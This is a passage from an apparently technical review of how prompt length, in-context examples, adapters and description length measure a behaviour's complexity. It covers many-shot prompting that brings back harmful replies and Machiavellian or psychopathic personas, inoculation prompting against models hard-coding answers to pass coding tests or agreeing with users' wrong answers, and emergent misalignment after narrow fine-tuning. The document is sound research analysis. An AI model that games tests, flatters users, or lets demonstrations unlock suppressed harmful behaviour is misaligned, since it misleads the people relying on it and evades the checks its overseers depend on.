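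| Part of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power law | Bounded power law | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 11.4% | 8.1% |
| First 10% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| First 20% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| First 50% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The Bayesian formula clearly gave the best forecasts from the first 5% of the curve, but the plain power law had caught up at 10%. The formula helps when data are scarcest, which is also when a forecast is most useful. The result is narrow, though, because it comes from networks of at most 114 million parameters.

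The researchers knew the true prior for the small networks, so they could also check the formula's constants. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been, and were closer to equal when the examples were longer. Longer examples also tended to give a higher K, as we would expect if they carry more information.

The four formulas again fitted about equally well on seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their average errors ranged from 16.0% for the logistic curve to 16.8% for the power law, with the Bayesian formula at 16.3%. The errors varied widely between tasks. The Bayesian formula's error was under 1% for the largest Llama model on one personality test, but 121% for Gemma 2B on a set of harmful requests. The fits were worst on these requests, the dataset most relevant to safety, where the Bayesian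 formula's error was at least 19% for every model.

Arora and colleagues write that their formula accurately predicts when examples will bring back suppressed behavior. For the real models, however, they fitted the formula to whole curves and did not report forecasts from the first few examples, which would be stronger evidence if correct.

### Does post-training change the prior or the learning?

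If post-training only lowers a behavior's prior, the model still has the skill and needs a fixed number of extra examples to show it. If post-training damages the skill or makes examples less effective, the behavior may return slowly or only in part.

Arora and colleagues first studied this in the small networks, fine-tuning them on text from only one of the five sources and fitting the formula again. With modest fine-tuning, the prior shifted strongly toward that source, while the networks' knowledge of the other sources changed little. The shift was abrupt once fine-tuning passed a threshold, which was higher for larger networks. Heavier fine-tuning also lowered the probabilities the networks gave to correct continuations from the other sources.

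Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one output over another, changed more than the prior. It lowered the probabilities of correct continuations, even for the favored source. It also changed the shape of the curves, so all four formulas fit worse as training continued. Whether post-training changes more than the prior therefore depends on the method and amount of training.

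Arora and colleagues then compared the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version. The fitted priors for harmful replies and for three undesirable personas were lower after instruction tuning, but the posteriors still approached their maximum as the prompts grew. So behavior that post-training has suppressed can return if the context contains enough demonstrations of it. They conclude that instruction tuning changes only the prior over tasks, not the model's knowledge of them.

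Their own fitted constants complicate this conclusion:

| Dataset | K, pretrained | K, instruction-tuned | P₊, pretrained | P₊, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false statements | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Logic questions | 0.03 | 1.54 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellian persona | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissistic persona | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
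| Psychopathic persona | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Harmful requests | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

If instruction tuning had changed only the prior, K and P₊ would be about the same before and after it. On the three personas, K fell by more than half, which could mean that examples became less effective. But P₊ rose from around 0.6 to nearly 1, so each example may also have separated the two tasks more sharply. The evidence per example depends on both K and the ratio of P₊ to P₋, so K alone doesn't show whether examples worked faster or slower after tuning.

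The harmful requests show the opposite pattern, with a higher K and a much lower P₊. The fit predicts that even with a very long prompt, the instruction-tuned model would be less likely than the pretrained one to give the target reply. Instruction tuning may have partly removed the behavior. The result could also come from the scoring, which measured only the probability of a fixed opening phrase, or from the poor fit on this dataset.

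The evidence for this pair of models supports fairly well the claim that the priors are lower, but not the claim that nothing else changed. Comparing example counts before and after post-training would combine all of these changes in one number.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners, since the other formulas fit about as well. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a more direct test. If the order of the data carries no information, an exact Bayesian predictor's forecast stays the same on average when it is given more data sampled from its own predictions, which is called the martingale property.

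Suppose a predictor starts with every coin bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. After seven heads and three tails, it gives the next flip an 8/12 chance of heads, or 66.7%. If it then generates a flip from its own forecast and updates on the result, the forecast rises to 9/13 after heads and falls to 8/13 after tails. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 66.7% again. If a predictor's forecasts drift on average, its generated flips have shifted its estimate even though they contain no new information about the coin.

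Falck and colleagues gave several models, including Llama 2 7B, GPT-3 and GPT-4, 50 coin flips and had them generate more. When generating 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, although GPT-4 often did not. When generating 100, more of them fell outside it. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly even with a moderate number of generated values. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

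A Bayesian learner's uncertainty about the coin should also halve each time the number of observed flips quadruples. The uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

They deliberately used small artificial datasets, and they acknowledge that minor errors can build up over a long run of generated data. A model with a 1% chance of going off course at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Someone measuring an example count avoids this problem by supplying real examples, but still has to deal with sensitivity to order. Language models often change their forecasts when exchangeable examples are reordered, whereas an exact Bayesian predictor would not.

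Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that these failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, and measure how much extra code length a model needs compared with a Bayesian predictor. After 256 observations, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.020 extra bits per prediction for sequences of two symbols and 0.039 for sequences of four. A model with 14 billion parameters needed about half as much. The predictions were also closer to those of a Bayesian learner than to the raw frequencies in the prompt, especially when there were few observations.

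These figures are for predictions mixed with a small amount of uniform probability, which limits the penalty for extreme mistakes. They were much higher when the model had to continue pairs of related numbers, at 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 bits after 100.

A loss of 0.02 bits is small next to the 0.53 bits that an average flip provides for telling the weighted coin from a fair one. It matters more when we recover a task's prior by adding up code lengths. An error of 0.02 bits at every step would total about 5 bits over 256 flips, nearly as much as the weighted coin's whole code length of 6.6 bits. So we can use example counts to detect large differences in prior probability if we know how informative the examples are, but a gap of a few bits could easily come from the model's departures from Bayes' rule.

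### Simpler concepts are easier to learn

*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) compares behaviors whose complexity was fixed in advance, which none of the curves above do. It uses an invented word, "bnik". Each example states how many objects there are, how many of them a person has, and whether the person has "bnik" of the objects. The model has to work out what the word means and apply it to a new case.

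The complexity of a concept is the number of operators in its shortest formula, where the operators are comparisons, multiplication, "and" and "or". "Less than 5" has a complexity of 1, and "between 5 and 10" has a complexity of 3 because its formula joins two comparisons with "and". The researchers discarded concepts that gave nearly the same answers as a simpler one, since a model could score well on those by learning the wrong rule. They then chose 18 concepts at each complexity from 1 to 5. Every prompt contained ten positive and ten negative examples.

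Accuracy fell as complexity rose in all four models. It dropped from 83% on the simplest concepts to 66% on the most complex for Gemma 2 9B, and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B. Guessing would give 50%. The correlation between complexity and average accuracy was between −0.85 and −0.96. It was statistically significant for every model except Qwen2-72B, where it was just short of significance. These correlations use only five averages per model, so they don't reflect the variation among concepts of equal complexity.

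This is the most direct evidence so far that models learn simple concepts more easily from examples, and the description language was fixed without reference to any model. But at least three things could produce the same pattern without a prior that favors short formulas:

- Simple concepts such as "less than 5" are probably more common in text, and the rot-13 results show how much frequency can matter.
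- A formula with five operators takes more steps to apply, so a model might do worse on it even after being told the rule.
- Twenty examples may leave more close rivals for some concepts than for others.

Stating each rule in words and measuring accuracy again would separate the second explanation from the others. The experiment also didn't vary the number of examples. It shows that accuracy after 20 examples falls with complexity, but measuring complexity by example count would require finding how many examples each concept takes to reach the same accuracy.

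### Order, format, choice and length

The order of the examples in a prompt can move the whole curve. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling the examples matters less in long prompts than in short ones, but that grouping examples with the same label hurts performance. A dataset sorted by label would therefore make a task look harder than it is. Averaging a model's predictions over many random orders reduces this problem, and Chlon and colleagues prove that this averaging never increases the expected extra code length.

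Examples also show the model the answer format and the set of possible labels. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that models rely mostly on these. The first few examples may therefore raise the score without conveying much about the task. One remedy is to state the format and labels in an instruction and count only the examples needed beyond that.

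*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) lists methods that select examples for their similarity to the test input or for diversity. Studies with many examples often draw one random set and reuse it for every test input, so an unusually good or bad set can shift the whole curve.

Better-matched examples can lower accuracy if they make the prompt too long. In one group of settings in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with ones retrieved from the training data cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer retrieved examples, to match the original prompt length, brought accuracy back to about 68%. As high-quality prompts grew longer, accuracy eventually fell below that of a prompt with no examples.

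Length makes it especially hard to compare two behaviors whose examples differ in size. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that a geometry example with its reasoning written out can be about 30 times as long as an example from a set of customers' banking questions. If a model starts to do worse at a certain number of tokens, the geometry task reaches that point with about a thirtieth as many examples. Its curve could flatten early even if the two tasks had the same prior and equally informative examples. Padding the shorter examples with neutral text would equalize the lengths, but the padding might itself distract the model.

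## Comparing prompts with changes to the weights

Post-training changes a model's weights, while text prompts, soft prompts and examples do not. We could learn more about post-training from prompt length if behaviors that need only a short prompt also needed only a small change to the weights. To check this, we need to measure the size of a weight change, preferably in a unit that also applies to prompts.

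### How small a weight change can be

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of directions along which the weights have to move for the model to learn the task. To measure it, we pick d random directions in weight space, train the weights only along those directions, and look for the smallest d that gives a satisfactory score. *Exploring Universal Intrinsic Task Subspace via Prompt Tuning* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which a few hundred directions were enough to adapt a language model to a single task.

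Another measure is the rank of an adapter, a small set of trained values added to a frozen model. LoRA, a widely used kind of adapter, changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, A is d × r and B is r × k. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can act on. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), rank-32 adapters matched the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning, on both GSM8K and MATH-500, a harder set of math problems. This held for four pairs of models, and the number of trained values was less than 0.5% of the model's parameter count.

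Rank is a coarse unit, because an adapter of rank 1 already has about 3 million trained values on Llama3-8B. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, get far below this by training only a short list of numbers, v₁ to v_u:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V describe the directions in which W acts most strongly, and the main experiments keep two of these directions. The P's are small, fixed random matrices. All the weight matrices in the model can share the same v's, so the whole change can depend on a single number. This is close to the test for intrinsic dimension, except that the allowed directions come partly from the model's own weights.

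They used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on hard math problems. The last column averages six math tests, including GSM8K.

| Trained values | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

Thirteen values recovered about two-thirds of the average improvement from training the whole model, and 196 values recovered 87%.

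The paper's best-known result seems larger. Morris and colleagues trained 13 values on GSM8K itself, which raised the model's score on that test from 76% to 91%. But the table lists the model's score before this training as 88.2%. That figure comes from another team's evaluation, which probably used a different prompt or scoring method. If so, much of the 15-point gain may come from the model learning to meet the requirements of one test setup.

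Thirteen trained values at 16 bits each take 208 bits, about as many as a twelve-token prompt at 17 bits per token. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs, and that training may only change its style, for instance by making its answers longer. A search for the best twelve-token prompt would show whether it can do as much as the 13 values.

The number of values needed also depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained values and 95% with 120. When the model learned to imitate worked solutions instead, it reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suspect that imitation wastes capacity because it trains the model to reproduce every token of a solution, including those that don't matter for the answer. A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, but that bit is about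 the answer. Imitation needed changes 100 to 1,000 times as large for the same performance. A count of trained values is therefore an upper bound on the number needed, like the length of a prompt found by search, and a better training method can lower it greatly.

These results cover only math. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained values as Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer values, just as larger T5 models needed fewer vectors.

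The number of fine-tuning examples varies even more with the method. Morris and colleagues cite one study in which a thousand examples were enough to teach reasoning by imitation, and another in which reinforcement learning worked with a single problem under certain settings. The rank-32 adapters learned from 100 problems. These counts are hard to compare because reinforcement learning can use many graded attempts at one problem, while the rank-32 adapters learned from another model's probabilities for each token, which carry much more information than the text alone.

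### Turning every method into a program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid these mismatches by converting each method into a program and counting its bits. The length of any program that reaches the score δ with the model's weights is an upper bound on the task complexity C(T_δ | θ). They also define C(T_δ), the complexity without any model, and call the difference the information that the model contains about the task:

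I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Access to a model can't make the shortest program longer, because a program can ignore the model. And a program without access can include a full description of the weights. So, up to a small constant,

C(T_δ | θ) ≤ C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + K(θ)

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these definitions to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it which format to use. In their terms, the hypothesis holds that many tasks with a high C(T_δ) have a low C(T_δ | θ). They estimate only C(T_δ | θ). Estimating C(T_δ) would require finding the shortest program that solves the task without a pretrained model.

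A program based on a prompt stores a few training examples, sometimes with a handwritten explanation of the task. This text is compressed by arithmetic coding, using the model's token probabilities. When the program runs, it uses the model to decompress the prompt and puts it before every test question. The prompt therefore adds its code length under the model to the program's length.

A program based on training data stores a compressed set of examples and repeats the training. It decompresses the first batch with the original model, trains the model on that batch, decompresses the second batch with the updated model, and so on. Later examples take fewer bits because the model has learned from the earlier ones. (Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn a similar running total into a measure of its own, by subtracting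 the bits that the final model would still need for the same number of new examples.)

A program based on an adapter stores the trained values directly, normally at 16 bits each. One version also learns how much precision and what rank each matrix needs. If an adapter for a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs has rank r and q bits per value, it takes

q · r · (d_in + d_out) bits

This measure of complexity counts only the size of the finished program, not the training data or computing time used to produce it. An adapter trained on 395,000 math examples therefore counts as no more complex than an equally large adapter trained on ten.

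### What the Python libraries leave out

The reference machine is a Python interpreter with all its libraries, so the library code that runs a transformer, trains it, and does the arithmetic coding adds no bits to the program's length. The script that calls these libraries adds eight bits per character. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report 2,952 bits for a script that runs the model with no prompt, 3,704 for one that adds a prompt, and 2,832 for one that trains on a subset of the data.

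Script makes up a large part of the shortest programs. The paper's text doesn't name the method behind the 4,358-bit program that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, but the script sizes narrow it down. An ordinary LoRA adapter is far too big, since even a rank-1 adapter has millions of values. If the program used a prompt, 654 bits were left for the prompt itself. If it trained on eight examples, the smallest subset tested, it had 1,526 bits for them, or about 190 each. A prompt is more likely, because prompts produced most of the best programs at the shortest lengths, but the sizes don't rule out training.

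On the first assumption, the script makes up 85% of the program. Halving the prompt would shorten the program by only 7.5%, so comparing total lengths hides large differences between prompts. The script sizes are also somewhat arbitrary. The script that trains the model is shorter than the one that only runs it, and removing ten characters from a variable name would save 80 bits. None of this matters for programs of a million bits, but it matters a lot when two behaviors both have short prompts.

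Not counting library code toward program length also favors popular methods, which libraries are more likely to implement already. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that one could cheat by hiding a whole program in a library, which they avoid, but this milder bias remains. For example, the 13-value update takes only 208 bits, but unless a library already implements the method, the script also has to construct the random matrices and apply the change. The complete program would then probably take a few thousand bits, much like the one for Olmo3-32B.

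### The curve from prompts to adapters

For each model and task, Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score reached at each program length. The best short programs are mostly prompts, the best medium-length ones come from training on subsets, and the longest use adapters. These are some of their results for pretrained models. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, and the instruction test checks whether the model follows rules that software can verify, such as using no commas.

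| Model | Task | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | Grade-school math | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | Grade-school math | 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 3,992 | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | Grade-school math | 5 million | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | Following instructions | 25 million | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 | Grade-school math | 50 billion | 58.4% |

Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 BLEU on translation without help, so a very short program adds nearly 12 points. The last three rows give each model's best score and the program length that produced it.

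Most of what these programs use clearly comes from pretraining. With the same methods, a version of Olmo3-7B with random weights scored at most 1.1% on math. It still passed 26.6% of the instruction checks, presumably because nonsense can satisfy a rule such as using no commas.

The 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 are a very loose upper bound. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each take 48 billion bits, so this program evidently contains a complete set of new weights. Those weights came from training on a dataset that compresses to about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the dataset and repeated the training run would be over a thousand times shorter, if the run can be reproduced exactly. The programs that did store the full dataset evidently scored a little lower, perhaps because of different training settings.

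Post-training shortened the programs for both following instructions and math. On the instruction test, too, adding bits beyond about 10,000 made little difference to the post-trained Olmo3-7B's score. SmolLM3's best math score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after post-training. Both models' post-training data included training data for the instruction test and GSM8K, so the same caveat applies to these results.

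The order of the methods along the curve depends partly on which versions were tested. The prompts contained either unselected training examples, as many as fit in memory, or one handwritten explanation with two examples. There was no search for better wording, although Honda and colleagues' summaries show how much a short text can hold. All the adapters were at least as large as a rank-1 adapter. An update of 13 values would fall among the prompts, at the short end of the curve. The comparison omits soft prompts. Each soft-prompt vector of width 4,096 takes 65,536 nominal bits, so a short soft prompt would fall between the prompts and the adapters.

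Two other attempts failed to improve the curve. Training only the model's output layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate. The researchers also tried storing a small training set together with a few trained values that controlled how strongly each training step affected each layer. They can't tell whether this second attempt failed because the existing curve is already close to the true minimum or because the combination was poor.

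### Intrinsic dimension inside a soft prompt

Program length puts prompts and weight changes on one scale. Qin and colleagues connect the two by measuring intrinsic dimension for soft prompts instead of weights. They used BART-base, a small language model, and each soft prompt had 100 vectors, containing 76,800 trained numbers in total. They trained a soft prompt for each of 100 tasks, then trained one network to compress these prompts into short lists of numbers and another to expand the lists back into soft prompts. To train on a task after that, they froze the second network and adjusted only the short list it expanded.

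This method, with a list of 250 numbers, kept 97% of ordinary prompt tuning's performance on the original 100 tasks when given new training examples, and 83% on 20 tasks the networks had never seen. The 97% is weak evidence that the tasks are simple, because the frozen network could have stored the solutions, and picking one of 100 takes only seven bits. The 83% is more informative, but the frozen network still contributes information that the count of 250 leaves out. A network trained only on classification tasks worked poorly on other kinds of task.

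Qin and colleagues tried the same procedure with adapters in place of soft prompts, and adapters did better at every list length. Random directions also worked, both for soft prompts and for all the model's weights, but needed many more dimensions. So tasks have low-dimensional solutions in either space. These results are averages over tasks, so they don't show whether a task that needs many dimensions in one space also needs many in the other.

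*Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) builds an eight-dimensional space for weight changes by fine-tuning one copy of a model per task and finding the directions the copies span. A set of models can't span more directions than it has members, so the dimension count probably reflects the number of tasks more than their simplicity.

### Writing a prompt into the weights

Context distillation turns a prompt into a change to the weights. We run the model with the prompt on many inputs, then train a copy to give the same output probabilities without the prompt. If the training succeeds, the copy shows the behavior on its own.

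This gives a useful inequality. A program can store the prompt, have the model generate inputs, and carry out the distillation. Therefore

bits for the weight change ≤ bits for the prompt + c

where c is the length of the distillation script and doesn't depend on the prompt. The new weights may differ from the old ones in billions of places, but they contain no more information than the prompt and the procedure that produced them. A behavior with a short prompt is therefore also simple as a weight change if we count bits, as long as distillation works for it. The reverse doesn't follow. Zhang and colleagues' soft prompts recovered most of the effect of reinforcement learning, but no known procedure turns every weight change into a prompt.

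For a single input, the conversion from prompt to weights can be exact. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider a transformer layer in which attention feeds into a small network whose first weight matrix is W. For a given token, let a be the attention output without the context and a′ the output with it. We want a change M to the weights that has the same effect as the context, so that (W + M)a = Wa′. The smallest such change is

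M = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

and it has rank one. To check the formula, multiply M by a. Since aᵀa equals |a|², this gives W(a′ − a), exactly the difference that the context makes. In a ten-layer transformer trained on a simple regression task, the outputs with the context and those with changed weights agreed to about 10⁻⁶. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token and any layer of a more realistic transformer, with additional changes to the bias terms (the constants that a layer adds to its results).

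The low rank follows from the setup, so it isn't evidence that prompts act as simple weight changes. The equation only specifies what M does to one vector, and a rank-one matrix is always enough for that. A single word and a 10,000-token document both give rank one.

However, M depends on the token. Suppose W is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The context changes the attention output from (2, 0) to (2, 1) for one token and from (0, 2) to (1, 2) for another. M then has to turn (2, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 2) into (1, 0). No rank-one matrix can do both, because all its outputs lie along a single line. The matrix with zeros on the diagonal and 0.5 in the other two positions works, and it has rank two. Each additional input can add another such requirement, so a fixed adapter may need a high rank to replace even a short prompt.

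Dherin and colleagues point out that a fixed change to the weights generally can't reproduce a context's effect exactly, so they compute the single change that comes closest for a set of sample inputs. They tested this on a one-layer transformer trained on regression, using up to 100 samples. The approximation also worked well on new inputs once the set was large enough. This result is still far from showing that one small weight change can replace an instruction in a language model.

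### Short as a prompt, long as an adapter

Prompt length does limit the rank of a weight change in a simplified kind of transformer that uses linear attention. Linear attention omits the step that makes the attention shares add up to 1, so each context token contributes a fixed rank-one matrix, and n tokens together contribute a fixed matrix of rank at most n.

Ordinary attention breaks this connection, as we can see in a single layer. Suppose one prompt token takes half of the attention from every input token, and ignore the path by which inputs bypass the attention. By Petrov and colleagues' formula, the attention output changes from t to ½v + ½t, where v is a fixed vector. The next weight matrix then gives

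W(½v + ½t) = ½Wt + ½Wv

To get this result without the prompt, we have to halve W and add the fixed vector ½Wv to the bias. The change to the matrix is −½W, which normally has full rank, so matching a one-token prompt, the shortest possible, normally requires a LoRA adapter of the highest possible rank. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, the adapter needs rank 4,096 and about 34 million trained values, twice as many as W itself contains.

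The change is simple despite its high rank. An adapter that could scale the matrix and add a bias would need only 4,097 values, one for the scale and 4,096 for the bias. The rank is high because of how LoRA represents changes, just as a short rule can become a very long table when written out.

Some changes to attention patterns need only a small adapter but cannot be made with a prompt. Suppose a layer gives the smallest digit the most attention, using a single direction in its internal vectors to represent size. If three digits have attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. A rank-one weight change can reverse that direction, which changes the scores to −2, −1 and 0, and the shares to 9%, 24% and 67%. A prefix leaves the ratios between the text positions' shares unchanged in this layer, so no prompt of any length can reverse their order.

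The argument is exact only for one layer. But Petrov and colleagues' four-layer model learned a counting task from a small weight change and not from a prefix, which suggests that the problem can persist in slightly deeper networks.

### When the rankings should agree

Suppose a measure m, expressed in bits, can fall below the true complexity of a behavior by at most c and exceed it by at most s:

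C(T) − c ≤ m(T) ≤ C(T) + s

If the true complexities of two behaviors differ by more than c + s, every measure within these limits ranks them in the same order. Reciting 10,000 random yes-or-no answers takes about 10,000 bits however we supply them, so a measure with a few thousand bits of slack should rank reciting them as more complex than answering in French.

The order is much less certain for behaviors that the model can already show on request. Their prompts may differ by only a few dozen bits, while the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter on Llama3-8B takes about 48 million bits, so the slack is far larger than the differences we want to detect. For some behaviors, such as the reversed attention pattern in a single layer, prompt length has no finite limit.

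If a measure doesn't count bits, its units (such as ranks, trained values or examples) must also carry about the same amount of information for both behaviors. The thresholds have to be comparable too, which is difficult even with bits, the common unit Vergara-Browne and colleagues use. On Olmo3-7B, the best instruction-following score took five times as many bits as the best math score, but the first counts obeyed rules and the second counts correct answers.

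Nobody seems to have computed the rank correlation between prompt length and any weight-space measure across a range of behaviors. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare methods within each task, and their three main tasks would be too few to test a ranking, because two unrelated measures would put three tasks in the same order one time in six.

A proper test might use 30 behaviors on one model and set each threshold at the same share of the best achievable improvement. Researchers would search for the shortest prompt and the smallest adapter for each behavior, using the same training examples, and repeat both searches to see how stable each ranking is. They should also report the correlation between prompt length and adapter size separately for behaviors that the model already shows on request. Otherwise a few tasks that require long random lists could produce a high overall correlation,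 even if the two measures disagreed on all the other behaviors.

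## What prompt length says about a model's trained dispositions

Even if prompt length and adapter size put behaviors in exactly the same order, that wouldn't tell us which behaviors training produces. To get from "a short prompt elicits this behavior" to "training is likely to produce it", we need two premises:

1. Training tends to make the smallest change to a model that fits the training data.
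2. If a short prompt elicits a behavior, a small change to the weights can produce it.

If both are true, then among behaviors that fit the training data equally well, training will tend to produce the ones with short prompts. A prompt of a few words makes a chat model answer in French, but training it on English answers won't, because French answers would fit the data badly. Prompt length can help predict the outcome only when different behaviors fit the data equally well, as telling the truth and pleasing the grader do.

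The argument also requires "small" to mean the same thing in each premise. Context distillation supports the second premise if we measure the change in bits. But gradient descent doesn't minimize bits, and a one-token prompt can correspond to an adapter of the highest possible rank.

### Prompts that limit what training changes

The most relevant evidence on the first premise comes from inoculation prompting, which two teams introduced in 2025. When the training data show a trait that developers don't want, they add an instruction to show that trait to the training prompts, and leave it out when people use the model. If the instruction already makes the training answers likely, training has less to change in the model.

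In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated requests in English, but still often in capitals. They suggest that when a prompt makes a trait less surprising, training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior everywhere.

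In another experiment, researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then limited how much the model learned to speak Spanish, about as well as the direct instruction did. The same words had no such effect before the model learned about Bob. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well. The effect therefore depends on what the model has learned about the words, as prompt complexity does.

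Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, give a rough formula for the effect:

change in the trait without the prompt = k · (T* − Tₛ)

Here T* is the level of the trait in the training answers, Tₛ is the level the prompt elicits before training, and k is the share of the training effect that carries over once the prompt is gone. If the training answers score 80 out of 100 for flattery and k is 1, training raises flattery by 20 points when the prompt already elicits a score of 60, and not at all when it elicits 80. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 for most of the eight traits measured.

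The formula predicts that prompts that elicit a trait more strongly before training will limit its spread better. Wichers and colleagues found a positive correlation in four of the five cases they tested:

| Unwanted trait | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding answers to pass coding tests | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with users' wrong math answers | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
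| Relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Harassment in replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |

These figures probably overstate how well the rule distinguishes between serious candidates. The comparison included neutral and irrelevant instructions, which mostly elicit little of the behavior and inoculate badly. They would produce a positive correlation even if elicitation strength made no difference among the other prompts. For the math answers, three prompts elicited a lot of agreement but barely inoculated. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave", although the two are equally long.

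Strong elicitation isn't necessary either. A worked example of hard-coding didn't make Mixtral hard-code answers before training, but it was still an effective inoculation. In the fifth case, the pretrained Qwen 2 model didn't hard-code answers under any of the prompts, so the rule couldn't rank them, yet training with them still reduced hard-coding. Measuring elicitation is therefore reasonable for discarding bad prompts but unreliable for finding the best one.

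*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) replicated the basic effect for six traits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and for one of them, an "evil" persona, on three other models. Inoculation reduced the trait in all nine settings. Before training, prompts asking for the evil persona lowered the Qwen model's loss on evil answers from 3.70 to 3.36 nats per token, so in Pass's sense they were worth about half a bit per token. Neutral prompts raised the loss to 3.83. After training, 97% of the trait remained with random prompts and 95% with neutral prompts.

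This supports the idea that training changes a model less when it already predicts the training answers well. But Grant and colleagues also tested adding a fixed "evil" vector to the model's activations during training. At the strengths where this worked well, it prevented the trait while raising the loss, so a low training loss is not the only thing that can prevent a trait from spreading.

Inoculation supports only a weak version of the first premise. The formula has no term for prompt length. Without an inoculation prompt, it predicts that training will bring the trait to its level in the data, however hard the trait was to elicit before. To test the full inference, researchers would need many pairs of behaviors, with both behaviors in a pair fitting the same training data equally well, and a measured prompt length for each behavior. They could then check whether training usually produces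 the behavior with the shorter prompt.

### Behaviors that training can reach and instructions cannot

A behavior can be a likely result of training even if no short prompt elicits it. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, built three cases where inoculation prompting fails for lack of a prompt that elicits the behavior. In one, they trained a model to write French in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount that depends on its position in the word. The model couldn't use the cipher when instructed to, but it slowly learned to from examples. The quality of its decoded French was close to 0 after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000 and above 0.20 after 50,000.

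In another case, a chat model refused the inoculation prompt's instruction to write hate speech, and the prompt then failed to stop the model from learning hate speech in training. The third case used a pretrained model that followed instructions unreliably. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in all three cases.

Adapters worked better, and they worked in all three cases. Riché and colleagues trained one adapter to produce the unwanted trait, kept it attached but frozen while they trained a second adapter on the task, and then removed the first. This method only requires that training can produce the trait.

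So failing to elicit a behavior with an instruction is weak evidence that training won't produce it. The slow progress on the cipher does fit the idea that behaviors far from a model's existing skills take more training. But a more thorough search might have found a prompt that worked where Riché and colleagues' instructions failed, especially for the hate speech, which the model refused to write but could presumably produce.

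### Broad misalignment from narrow examples

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that more than 95% of OLMo 3 7B's answers to a set of test questions counted as aligned before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% were misaligned, including some answers about everyday relationships and the model's view of the world.

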